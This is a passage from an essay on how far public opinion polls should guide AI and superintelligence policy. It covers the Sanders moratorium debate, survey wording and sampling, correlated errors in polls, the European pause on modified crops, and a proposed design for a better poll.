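Sanders has also used polls to argue for a national moratorium on new data centres. His Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites Quinnipiac's polling, including a finding that only 5% of Americans think the people leading AI's development represent their interests. The most relevant figure he gives is that 65% oppose a data centre in their own community, but some of those people may be content to have one built elsewhere.

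According to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, he told the Senate in December that voters in the midterm elections had responded well to opposition to AI "in every part of this country". Voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures restricting data centres. But Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, points out that these campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The results are good evidence that people want a say over what companies build near them, but very weak evidence about superintelligence.

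Other people use the polls to work out how to win elections. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster quoted in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), called it a "big strategic error" for Democrats not to own the issue. He warned that Vice President JD Vance might support a data-centre moratorium before they did. A party could follow that advice without learning whether a moratorium would make anyone safer.

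### The case for following the polls

People who bear a risk have a claim to decide whether to accept it. A surgeon knows far more than her patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. If superintelligence could kill everyone, everyone is in the patient's position, and nobody can opt out individually. But people with diseases that a superintelligence might cure would bear the risk of not building it, and a majority of Americans cannot consent for Indians or for people not yet born. Still, a national majority comes closer to consent than the decision of a few companies.

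Companies are already making such decisions. Phillips reports that two days before Sanders's December speech, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, to be revised over time. Where to set those limits is hardly a technical question, and a government that ignores public opinion on it leaves the decision to people like Altman and Brockman.

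Supporters of following the polls also point out that polls repeatedly find majorities for caution. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The split was 52% to 9% in Pew's survey, where 37% chose a middle answer, and 55% to 34% in Quinnipiac's. He excluded panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random sample.

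Roser's title goes a little too far. Blue Rose Research found 44% of Americans optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic, though it used the kind of online panels that Roser excluded. All five of his comparisons are about AI in general. They make it hard to claim that the public is enthusiastic about AI, but they don't show what people want done about superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute called the results of its own survey a "clear mandate" for policymakers and industry to advance cautiously, educate people and involve scientific institutions that the public trusts. Only 5% of respondents wanted the fastest possible development, so the survey is decent evidence that the public doesn't want a race. But the mandate is so vague that almost any other policy would satisfy it, including several that the institute would consider far too weak.

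The last argument is that a government that waits for visible harm may find the technology too entrenched to control, as Collingridge argued, and voters may not press it to act sooner. Jain found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. He compares this with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, a strong reaction after the harm would come too late to help.

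### The case against

The public knows little about AI, and its answers to poll questions change with the wording. Opponents of using polls to guide policy add that people's beliefs about AI may come from bad sources. Sajadieh (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame*, a co-written Washington Post essay. It reports that 84% of people surveyed in China were excited about AI, compared with 38% in the United States, and warns that public opinion decides whether democracies can tell "real risk" from "manufactured panic".

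In *VET*, a framework for analysing what people say about AI, Morris (2026) sorts exaggeration into four types: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. These categories are useful because they recognise that the public can be too calm as well as too frightened. Someone influenced by "denial", for example, might oppose a ban on superintelligence only because they think the whole subject is marketing.

Others give ordinary reasons for the hostility. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), says many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of their experience with technology over the past 20 years. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, points to data centres and to the trust technology companies had lost before AI arrived. According to MIT News, the political scientist Adam Berinsky thinks AI's ratings are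 not so bad compared with Americans' low confidence in big business, Congress and newspapers. These reasons explain dislike of AI companies better than caricature does, but they are less useful for explaining beliefs about superintelligence, which nobody has experienced.

The difference between Chinese and American opinion is harder to interpret. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger both countries, so the two publics can't both be right about how dangerous it is. Each could still be making a reasonable choice about how much risk to accept, since Americans may expect to benefit less and have less faith in the people in charge. According to the same essay, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with a global average of 54%.

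Polls often leave out what people would give up by slowing AI development. In an Ipsos survey included in *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 66% thought AI development needed to slow down and 76% thought people needed to keep up with it. Neither statement mentions a downside. Gallup did better by asking about safety "even if it means slowing down", and 80% still chose safety, according to Demand Progress' *Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People* (2025). But that wording doesn't say which benefits would be delayed.

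The harm from a policy can be large and hard to see. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* recounts how public opposition after the Fukushima accident led Germany to close its nuclear power stations. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced some of the lost power. A poll limited to whether nuclear power was dangerous would not have covered these deaths.

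Officials who reject a slowdown mostly warn of losing to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, called Sanders's data-centre moratorium "China First", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models. Sanders replies that the United States and China could negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports both positions.

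Voters are poorly placed to judge that dispute. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. But 36% thought China was already ahead, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. Someone who believes China leads may support a slowdown because they see no American lead to lose, or oppose it because they want the United States to catch up. Policymakers can't tell from an answer about slowing down why the person gave it or whether they are mistaken about who leads.

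Poll sponsors choose the sample as well as the questions. The AI Policy Institute aims to convince policymakers of the need for oversight, and has a sister group that builds support for legislation. For *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, it polled voters in eight states, including Michigan, Georgia and North Carolina. The results may be accurate, but an institute that polls "battleground" voters is trying to get the attention of politicians who need their votes.

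### Do a thousand errors cancel out?

The best-known defence of an ill-informed public is that individuals make mistakes in all directions, so the mistakes largely cancel out in the total. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made this argument in *The Rational Public* (1992), which studied more than a thousand questions that American pollsters had repeated over fifty years. They found that overall opinion had not changed significantly on more than half of the questions, and where it had, the change was usually a sensible response to events.

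This works only if people make their mistakes independently. Take a seven-point scale of support for building superintelligence, and call a person's error the gap between her answer and the one she would give if fully informed. Suppose that these errors have a standard deviation σ and that any two people's errors have a correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of n people contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by n²:

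variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The square root of this is the standard error. The table gives it for σ = 1, or one point on the scale.

| People polled | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

If people's errors have a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand people are about as informative as ten people whose errors are independent, and polling the whole country would hardly improve on that. An error of 0.32 points is large compared with the fall in Americans' support for AI development that Jones measured between 2024 and 2026, which was about half a point on a scale of the same length.

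Shared media coverage could easily produce such a correlation. If everyone sees the same frightening clip, their answers all move the same way. The correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in errors that comes from influences people have in common. A pollster can't measure ρ from one survey, because all the respondents have seen the same coverage, and the published margin of error ignores it. The formula also doesn't show which way the public is wrong. Alarming stories may have made people too hostile to superintelligence, or newspapers that present AI as inevitable may have made them too resigned to it.

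Page and Shapiro knew that leaders and the press could mislead the whole public at once. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels thought the problem was much worse. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argued that most people choose a party because of the groups they belong to and then adopt many of its policies, so officials who follow public opinion may be following views that people took from the officials' own party. They also argued that voters punish governments for events no government controls. Their most famous example is that President Wilson lost votes in New Jersey beach towns after shark attacks in 1916, although Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall have since disputed the evidence.

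If one party misled its supporters and the other misled an equal number just as far in the opposite direction, the errors would cancel in the national average. There may be less cancelling on AI than on an older, more partisan issue, because party lines are still unsettled and both sides see much of the same news. Matt Levendusky, who works on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, says that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do", so if politicians are waiting for the polls, neither group is getting much guidance from the other.

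### Ends and means

Polls are more useful for questions about ends than for questions about means. Experts in machine learning have no special authority on ends, such as how much risk is acceptable, who should decide and whom people trust. But whether a means such as licences, audits, a pause or a treaty would keep the risk low enough depends on how AI systems behave, how companies would evade a rule and what other governments would do, and a majority can be wrong about all of these.

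A poll question about a goal can look like a question about how to reach it. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 86% wanted an "off switch", a guaranteed way to shut down the most powerful systems. The institute says the question named no mechanism, and it lists several candidates: controls on specialized chips, powers to restrict a model already in use, and physical access to the power supply. Researchers still regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. Legislators can fairly conclude that people want humans to stay in control, but not that they support licensing chips or that licensing would work.

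Policymakers can more directly use answers to questions about who should decide, because people can hold views on this without understanding how a language model works. In the same survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would stop states from regulating it at all.

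Polls on trust are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found that international scientific organizations were the most popular choice to determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies close behind. Yet only 31% trust the American government to regulate AI responsibly. People may want an agency to have the power without expecting the present government to use it well, which would be a reason to give the agency some independence from the president.

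Even when a poll asks about goals, the majority's answer is only evidence of people's priorities. People may not have thought about how much risk they would accept, and Achen and Bartels would expect many to adopt their party's answer. But even when people misjudge their own priorities, expertise in machine learning does not give anyone else the right to set those priorities for them.

### Cases where they are hard to separate

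Some people support a ban on superintelligence because they fear extinction, and others because they think humans should never create their successors. Pollsters can separate the two groups by asking whether people would still oppose superintelligence if scientists agreed that it was safe. Those who say yes object on principle, so better safety engineering would not satisfy them. In a 2025 poll, 30% chose "never" when they could have chosen to wait for proof of safety. That share is a rough estimate of the group's size, though some of them may have doubted that such proof was possible.

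William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said that even a 5% chance of disasters such as a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great, according to Common Dreams. He then called for a pause on AI models and data centres. A voter could share his aim of avoiding that risk but disagree with the means, because she thinks an American pause would only move the work abroad. If a pollster read her the whole statement and asked whether she agreed, neither "yes" nor "no" would represent her view.

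The risk a person will accept also depends on facts about the alternative. Someone might refuse a superintelligence with a 5% chance of causing extinction if the alternative were no superintelligence, but accept it if a rival government were about to build one with a 20% chance of doing so. Her values would be the same in both cases. A pollster who wants to measure her values therefore has to specify the alternative, even though nobody knows what it really is.

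A treaty is a means to an end, but one that lets foreign inspectors into American data centres also affects sovereignty, which many people value for its own sake. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported coordinating with allies on standards, lower support than most of the domestic measures received. Pollsters can find out whether people would accept inspections, but not whether inspections would catch a secret project.

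The distinction still holds in these cases if one applies it to parts of a question instead of whole policies. Polls about means are still useful because a law that people detest may not last. They show what the public will tolerate, but policymakers need other evidence to find out what works.

### Europe's pause on modified crops

Governments that follow early public opinion can hold up a new technology for years, as happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Public confidence in the crops fell in the late 1990s, and in June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, by which time it had introduced rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients.

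The fear that genetically modified food was unsafe to eat was probably mistaken. In 2016 a large review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that it was riskier than other food. European farmers lost access to useful crops, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU's delay in approving them had broken trade rules. But Europeans had also wanted to know what they were eating and to be able to refuse it, and the labels let them do both. The policy therefore served some of the public's ends, even though the public was probably wrong about safety.

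The pause was also easy to reverse. Europe could start approving modified crops again in 2004, after seeing other countries grow them, although only one, a maize grown mainly in Spain, ever became established there. A pause on superintelligence would be reversible in the same way, but it would protect people less, because a ban in one country would not protect its citizens from a superintelligence built in another. European fields stayed largely free of modified crops regardless of what American farmers planted.

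### A more useful poll

Polls on superintelligence need real respondents, but some firms now ask AI models to predict how people would answer. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared such predictions with real answers to nearly 300 questions and found an average difference of 12 percentage points. The simulation put the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres at 3%, when it was 25%. A method that is so inaccurate on a new issue people can already see is a poor choice for measuring opinion on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

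Publishing the raw data can expose invented results. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had invented most of its results, after a poll aggregator examined data the firm had supplied. Honest pollsters can also reach different results from the same data. *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (The Straits Times) describes an experiment in which five pollsters each adjusted one set of election data in their own way and got results up to five points apart. Publishing the questionnaire, the data and the weights lets critics repeat the calculation.

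A Senate committee that wanted to know what the public thought of the Sanders bill could commission a poll of 4,000 randomly chosen adults, divided into four groups of 1,000. One group would hear the bill's title, and another would hear a plain description that says superintelligence does not yet exist. A third would also hear the computing threshold and how it would affect existing chatbots, and the last would hear that China had not agreed to a ban. A difference of more than about 4 points between two groups would be too large to attribute to chance. Everyone could choose mandatory standards, a ban or no new rules, so that nobody had to support a ban just to reject the status quo.

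The pollsters could learn how much risk people accept by randomly varying the numbers in the question. Some respondents would consider a 1% chance of extinction and others 5% or 20%, and the ban would delay new cancer treatments by two, five or ten years. If support for the ban rose with the risk and fell with the delay, people would be weighing one against the other. If 60% supported the ban at every combination, that figure would not show how much risk people accept, though it might reflect a principle or a general dislike of AI.

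The committee should have pollsters interview the same people again after three months and after six, ideally once news coverage has shifted to other topics. The pollsters would also ask each person how much the issue matters to them, and report how many people changed their answers as well as the totals.

Meanwhile, a smaller random group could deliberate on options that include both a ban and rapid development. Pereira and Xing describe in *AI use needs a cautionary pause* how Singapore's government combines surveys with dialogues and focus groups to learn why people hold a view and which trade-offs they would accept. Open meetings attract people with strong views, so the committee would need to recruit this group the same way as the main sample. If the poll showed 60% support for a ban and support in the deliberating group fell from 60% to 35%, the committee would have good reason not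 to treat the poll figure as a settled demand. If the group's support stayed at 60% and its members could explain the case for building superintelligence, senators who opposed the ban would find the result much harder to dismiss.
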